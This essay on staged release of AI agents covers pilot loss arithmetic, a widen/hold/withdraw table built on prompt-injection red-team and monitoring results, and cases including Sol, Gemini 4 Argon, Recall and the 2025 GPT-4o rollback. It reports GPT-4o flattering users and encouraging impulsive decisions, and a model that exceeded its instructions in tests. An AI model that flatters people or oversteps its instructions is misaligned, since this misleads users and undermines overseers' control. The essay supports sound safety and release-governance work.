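The last requirement is to estimate how the next group will differ from the testers. In the invented pilot, 1,000 testers each gave the agent 150 tasks a month, 1 task in 10,000 encountered an attack, 10 per cent of attacks succeeded, and each success cost $200. The expected loss was $300 a month. Suppose the next stage admits 10,000 people. A fifth of them will use work accounts, where a successful attack costs $5,000, and the attack rate will double because attackers have heard of the product. The company should expect 300 attacks a month, of which 30 will succeed at an average loss of $1,160 each. The total is $34,800 a month, which is 116 times the pilot's loss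 with only ten times as many users.

### An invented decision

The company in this example might have written the following table before admitting its first tester. It will widen access only if every result falls in the first column, and it will withdraw the agent if any result falls in the last column.

| | Widen | Hold | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in 1,000 new red-team attacks | 4 or fewer | 5 to 150 | More than 150 |
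| Serious failures found in the pilot | All fixed, and the fixes work on variants | At least one unfixed, but a safeguard contains it | At least one unfixed, with testers still exposed |
| Successful attacks on testers, including an estimate of those missed | 2 or fewer | 3 or 4 | 5 or more |
| Planted attacks that monitoring detects | At least 90% | 50% to 89% | Under 50% |
| Harmless tasks that safeguards interrupt | Under 1% | 1% or more | – |
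| Expected monthly loss in the next group | Under $5,000 | $5,000 or more | – |

The limit of 4 successes in the first row allows for chance. If 4 of 1,000 attacks succeed, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate of such attacks is below about 0.9 per cent. More than 150 successes would be clearly worse than the 11.2 per cent the company accepted at the start.

After 30 days, 3 of the 1,000 new attacks succeed and the fixes still work. The company estimates that attackers succeeded twice against testers. The safeguards interrupt 0.4 per cent of harmless tasks. Even at the upper limit for the attack success rate, about 0.8 per cent, the expected loss in the next group is only about $2,800 a month. But monitoring has detected 42 of 50 planted attacks, or 84 per cent.

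The company should hold even though five of the six results favour widening, because the result that failed casts doubt on one that passed. If monitoring misses more than the company thought, its estimate of two successful attacks may be too low.

The company can widen access later if it improves the monitoring and passes a test with 50 new planted attacks. It shouldn't keep repeating the test without changing the monitoring. If the monitoring still catches 84 per cent of attacks, it has a 17 per cent chance of catching the 45 of 50 needed to pass. Over three attempts, the chance of passing at least once is 42 per cent. The table should therefore require a documented change before each retest.

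### How three developers widened access

| | First outside group | Steps in between | Wide release | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's browser agent | 1,000 Max subscribers, 26 August 2025 | 10,000 testers, then the rest of the waiting list, in September; all Max subscribers in November; other paid plans in December | General availability, August 2026 | About a year |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 organisations, 26 June 2026 | None announced | 9 July 2026 | 13 days |
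| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Selected cyber defenders, 30 September 2026 | None announced | 13 October 2026 | 13 days |

By the end of 2025, customers on every paid Claude plan could use the browser agent as a beta, so general availability in August 2026 added no new class of customer. But the agent now acted without asking for approval of each step, unless the user switched this off. This was the most consequential widening of the year, and the number of users alone would not have shown it.

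Anthropic said its defences gave it the confidence to make the agent generally available, and cited red-team test results as support. It didn't say how many incidents the pilot had produced or how many would have kept the agent in beta. The long beta gave it time to improve the defences, but its published case for widening access would have been much the same without any testers.

Sol went from preview to general release much faster. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026) reported that from 9 July people could use it in ChatGPT, starting with the Plus plan, and through the API and GitHub's coding assistant. On the first day of the preview, OpenAI had said it planned general availability within weeks. It had started with a small group at the US government's request, and Khaleej Times' *OpenAI to launch powerful new GPT-5.6 model publicly on July 9* (2026) carried an AFP report that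 the government had approved the wider launch. The preview may therefore have ended when officials were satisfied, regardless of what the testers found.

*Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that Google would expand access to Argon to subscribers of AI Ultra, its most expensive plan, once it was convinced that the model was robust enough. Google gave no date and didn't say how it would measure robustness. Two weeks later, the model went to both Ultra subscribers and those on the cheaper Pro plan, according to *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026). Google may have had good evidence for releasing it to both groups at once, but starting with Ultra subscribers would have shown how the public safeguards worked with a smaller group.

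### What a company can learn in 13 days

Sol's preview began on a Friday and included a US public holiday, so it had only seven full working days. That is enough to learn about common problems. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI warned that safeguards might block or delay legitimate work, and said the preview would test whether people could still do their jobs. Suppose the partners made 10,000 harmless requests and the safeguards wrongly blocked 200. Assuming the requests were independent, OpenAI could estimate the false-block rate at 1.7 to 2.3 per cent, and it could read all 200 to find out why they were blocked.

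It is much harder to learn whether safeguards stop misuse, because OpenAI chose partners who were unlikely to attempt any. Human red-teamers continued to attack the model during the preview, and OpenAI had already run automated attacks that it said used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips. In July, IT Brief UK gave about the same total for all the automated work before general availability, so most of that work was probably done before the partners got access.

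Twenty organisations also provide only 20 trials of any failure that depends entirely on an organisation's combination of software. Even if none of them has a failure, up to 14 per cent of similar organisations could still have the dangerous combination.

Two weeks also leaves little time to retrain a large model. If testers find a serious weakness on the tenth day and the launch goes ahead on the thirteenth, the company will probably have to add a safeguard instead of retraining the model.

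A 13-day preview can still be reasonable when the model resembles its predecessor and the developer mainly wants to find false blocks. Both companies had also tested their models internally and could keep changing the safeguards after launch. But they described their models as large advances, which makes experience with earlier models a less reliable guide.

### What OpenAI and Google say they changed

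In its launch post, *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI credited expert organisations and trusted partners with helping to test and strengthen the defences during the preview, but did not list which defences changed. It also said that the cyber safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and that users could retry blocked requests on a less capable model. The retry option would be a sensible response to complaints from partners about false blocks, but OpenAI didn't say whether such complaints led to it.

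OpenAI described its approach as starting conservatively and loosening the safeguards as it learned from real use. The public launch therefore continued the experiment with far more people. This is a good way to handle false blocks, which waste users' time but which the company can correct, and a poor way to handle misuse, because what the company learns afterward doesn't undo the harm to the victims.

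Google gave similar reasons for starting small. Mint's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon* reported that the phased release would let the company improve its safety measures before giving the model to developers, businesses and consumers. Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled* listed the remaining work, including preventing cyber and biological misuse, strengthening resistance to prompt injection, and monitoring the model's reasoning so that staff could stop it. Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini model product, said starting this way "gives us more confidence".

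The early cyber defenders could not have tested much of that list. Google gave them Argon without its usual cyber guardrails, so their use showed what the model could do for defenders, but not how often the guardrails would block an ordinary programmer or how easily an attacker could get round them. Google needed testers with the public version to answer those questions. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* named several businesses among the early testers, including Deloitte and Ambience Healthcare, which may have helped answer some of those questions.

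At the launch, Google said public access followed initial safety testing with government and cybersecurity teams, according to Okonji's *Google Opens Global Public Access to Gemini 4 Argon App*. The statement did not name any change that resulted from this testing. Google's 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent external testing for several severe risks, while its section on the Fairwind Program, which gave the cyber defenders access, is about two pages long. This suggests that Google relied more on commissioned tests than on what early users encountered.

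thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomed the report's length but complained that he often couldn't tell what its scores meant. He also noticed a line in the shorter model card saying that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". A threshold reassures outsiders only if they know where the company set it, and when.

### When OpenAI overruled its testers

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it anyway on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had enough evidence to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

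OpenAI explained the decision the following week in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Nobody had explicitly flagged it during the hands-on testing, but some testers were concerned about changes in the model's tone and said that its behaviour felt slightly off. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial comparing the two versions seemed to like the new one. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that measured sycophancy. It decided that the favourable results outweighed the testers' impressions and later called this the wrong decision.

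OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought this had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. The trial with users then measured something very similar to what training had rewarded. People often enjoy flattery, so a flattering model could do well in both. The testers' vague complaint was valuable because it was the only evidence that didn't depend on whether users were pleased.

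A developer can't cancel a release every time someone feels uneasy, but it can test whether the concern is justified. OpenAI's staff could have written 200 messages describing obviously bad plans and counted how many each version of the model praised. If the old version had praised 20 and the new one 90, they would have had a result to weigh against the favourable ones, probably within a day. Written criteria could require such a test whenever two testers independently report the same change.

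OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a release even when the evidence was not numerical. It also promised an additional "alpha" phase in which users could opt in and give feedback before launch. It is unclear whether OpenAI introduced this phase as described. The Sol preview a year later was instead limited to a selected group of partners, and ordinary users couldn't volunteer.

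### Microsoft's delay of Recall

In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for a new class of Windows computers. It took frequent screenshots so that people could search for anything they had seen. Microsoft planned to include a preview on every new computer in this class from 18 June. Before then, security researchers got an early version running and found that it stored text from the screenshots in a database that malicious software could easily copy once the user had signed in.

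On 7 June, Microsoft said it would leave Recall off unless users turned it on, and would require them to verify their identity before searching it. Six days later, it removed the feature from the launch and said volunteers in its Windows Insider testing programme would try it first. Those volunteers got Recall in November, and the general release began in late April 2025, about ten months later than planned.

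Microsoft substantially changed Recall before bringing it back. It encrypted the screenshots, tied the keys to the user's face or fingerprint sign-in, and moved the processing into an isolated part of the computer. It also added a filter for passwords and card numbers, let people remove Recall completely, and paid an outside company to try to break in. The delay worked because Microsoft used it to redesign the system.

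The preview also showed that one repair, the filter, was incomplete. In December 2024, Tom's Hardware found that Recall still saved a credit-card number typed into a simple text editor. Recall could also save messages from people who had not consented, and no change to the user's computer could fix that. In May 2025, the messaging service Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default.

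Unlike in a normal pilot, outside researchers found Recall's worst faults before Microsoft had formally given any testers access. A company can't count on this. The researchers could examine Recall closely because it ran on their own computers, but outsiders can see much less of an agent that runs on a developer's servers.

Withdrawing access after release is more disruptive. The Associated Press reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on the government's orders days after releasing them. A developer should therefore also write down what evidence would justify restoring access, so that a mistaken withdrawal doesn't last longer than necessary.

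### How the decision goes wrong

A company may decide when to launch before it knows what the pilot will find. The clearest sign is an announcement that gives both the start of the pilot and the timing of the next stage. In May 2026, Google announced in its *Release notes* that trusted testers were getting Gemini Spark, an agent that works on users' tasks around the clock, and promised it to US AI Ultra subscribers "in the coming weeks". OpenAI made the same promise for Sol.

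A planned date does little harm if the company is willing to miss it. Google planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026 but eventually abandoned it. OpenAI stopped a version of Astra shortly before its planned release because the model had exceeded its instructions in tests, according to a headline in iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*. A company that has never delayed a release after a pilot gives outsiders less reason to believe its pilots affect its decisions.

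Another sign of trouble is a company widening access without publishing what it found. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's limits and test results. Google said it had tested the model before release and that the card was forthcoming. When a short version appeared, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune that Google might not have finished its safety testing. He also suggested a more innocent explanation, that Google might publish results only once a model reached all its users. Google was still calling the model a "preview" at the time. Labeling a model this way can therefore delay disclosure while the number of people at risk grows.

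Moved thresholds are harder to spot because companies rarely publish the original ones. In one visible case, OpenAI released GPT-2 in full although its detector was well short of the accuracy the company had said would probably be needed. New evidence can justify such a change, for instance if it shows that detection matters less than the company thought. The company should record the old and new thresholds, the reason for the change and its date, so that others can judge it. A change made after a failed test needs an especially good reason.

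A company may also treat a quiet pilot as proof of safety, although a rare fault can easily cause no incidents in a month. The warning sign is that the company says testers reported no serious incidents but doesn't give the number of tasks, the kinds of account involved or the share of planted attacks that monitoring caught.

### The cost of waiting

Companies have reasons to hurry. Google released Argon after months of delays, while trying to regain ground from OpenAI and Anthropic. iDNES.cz, citing Bloomberg, reported an analyst's estimate that training a comparable model can cost up to $400 million, which a company can recover only by selling access. Some Google employees doubted that Argon was as good at coding as its test scores suggested. Their doubts were about quality rather than safety, but a company under this much pressure may not welcome either kind.

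Delay can also hurt people outside the company. OpenAI argues that when safeguards block too much, defenders can't test and repair their systems, while attackers carry on with other models and existing tools. The same argument applies to holding a model back, most strongly when a preview has only 20 partners and so excludes most defenders. The argument is weaker when a trusted-access programme already gives defenders the model, because delaying the public release then hurts them much less. Google ran such a programme for Argon and added hundreds of partners to it on the day of the wider release.

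A developer can roughly compare the cost of delay with the expected benefit of more testing. Suppose each week of delay costs $1 million in lost benefits, an undiscovered fault would cause $50 million of damage, and four more weeks of testing have a 10 per cent chance of finding it in time. Waiting is worth $5 million and costs $4 million, so the developer should wait. If those weeks reveal nothing, another four might have only a 5 per cent chance. Waiting would then be worth $2.5 million and still cost $4 million, so the developer should release the system.

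Whether to wait depends on who pays for the damage. If the developer would bear only $10 million of it and outsiders would bear the rest, the first four weeks are worth $1 million to the developer, which will want to launch immediately. This is the main reason to give the power to refuse a launch to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on it.

### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, lists staged access as an example of a safety measure. A developer might limit API access to vetted users, widen it gradually based on monitoring after release, or initially keep the model's weights private. Under the code, measures should suit the risk, and not every model needs a pilot.

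The code is firmer about the decision itself. Companies that sign it must define in advance how much risk they will accept, and go ahead only if the model stays within that limit. If it doesn't, they must take appropriate action, such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. These rules closely resemble a written table with columns for widening, holding and withdrawing access. But the code's chapter covers severe risks such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control, so it would hardly apply to a browser agent that forwards someone's email to a thief.

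It does not require companies to publish a pilot's findings. They must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model and its risks, but they must publish a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce those risks. The AI Act's separate rules for testing high-risk systems in real conditions go further by requiring the developer to tell the national authority the final outcome, but the test's entry in the public register stays closed unless the developer agrees to open it.

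California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, and the largest developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require the report to cover what early users found. It also doesn't count access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model as deployment, so a developer could plausibly classify a trusted-tester pilot that way and publish nothing until the wider release.

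A useful rule could require developers to publish a one-page report when they widen access. It would list the number of testers and tasks, the serious incidents and how the developer discovered them, the changes made as a result, and the criteria the developer had written beforehand. The report would hardly help attackers, provided it left out details of unrepaired weaknesses.
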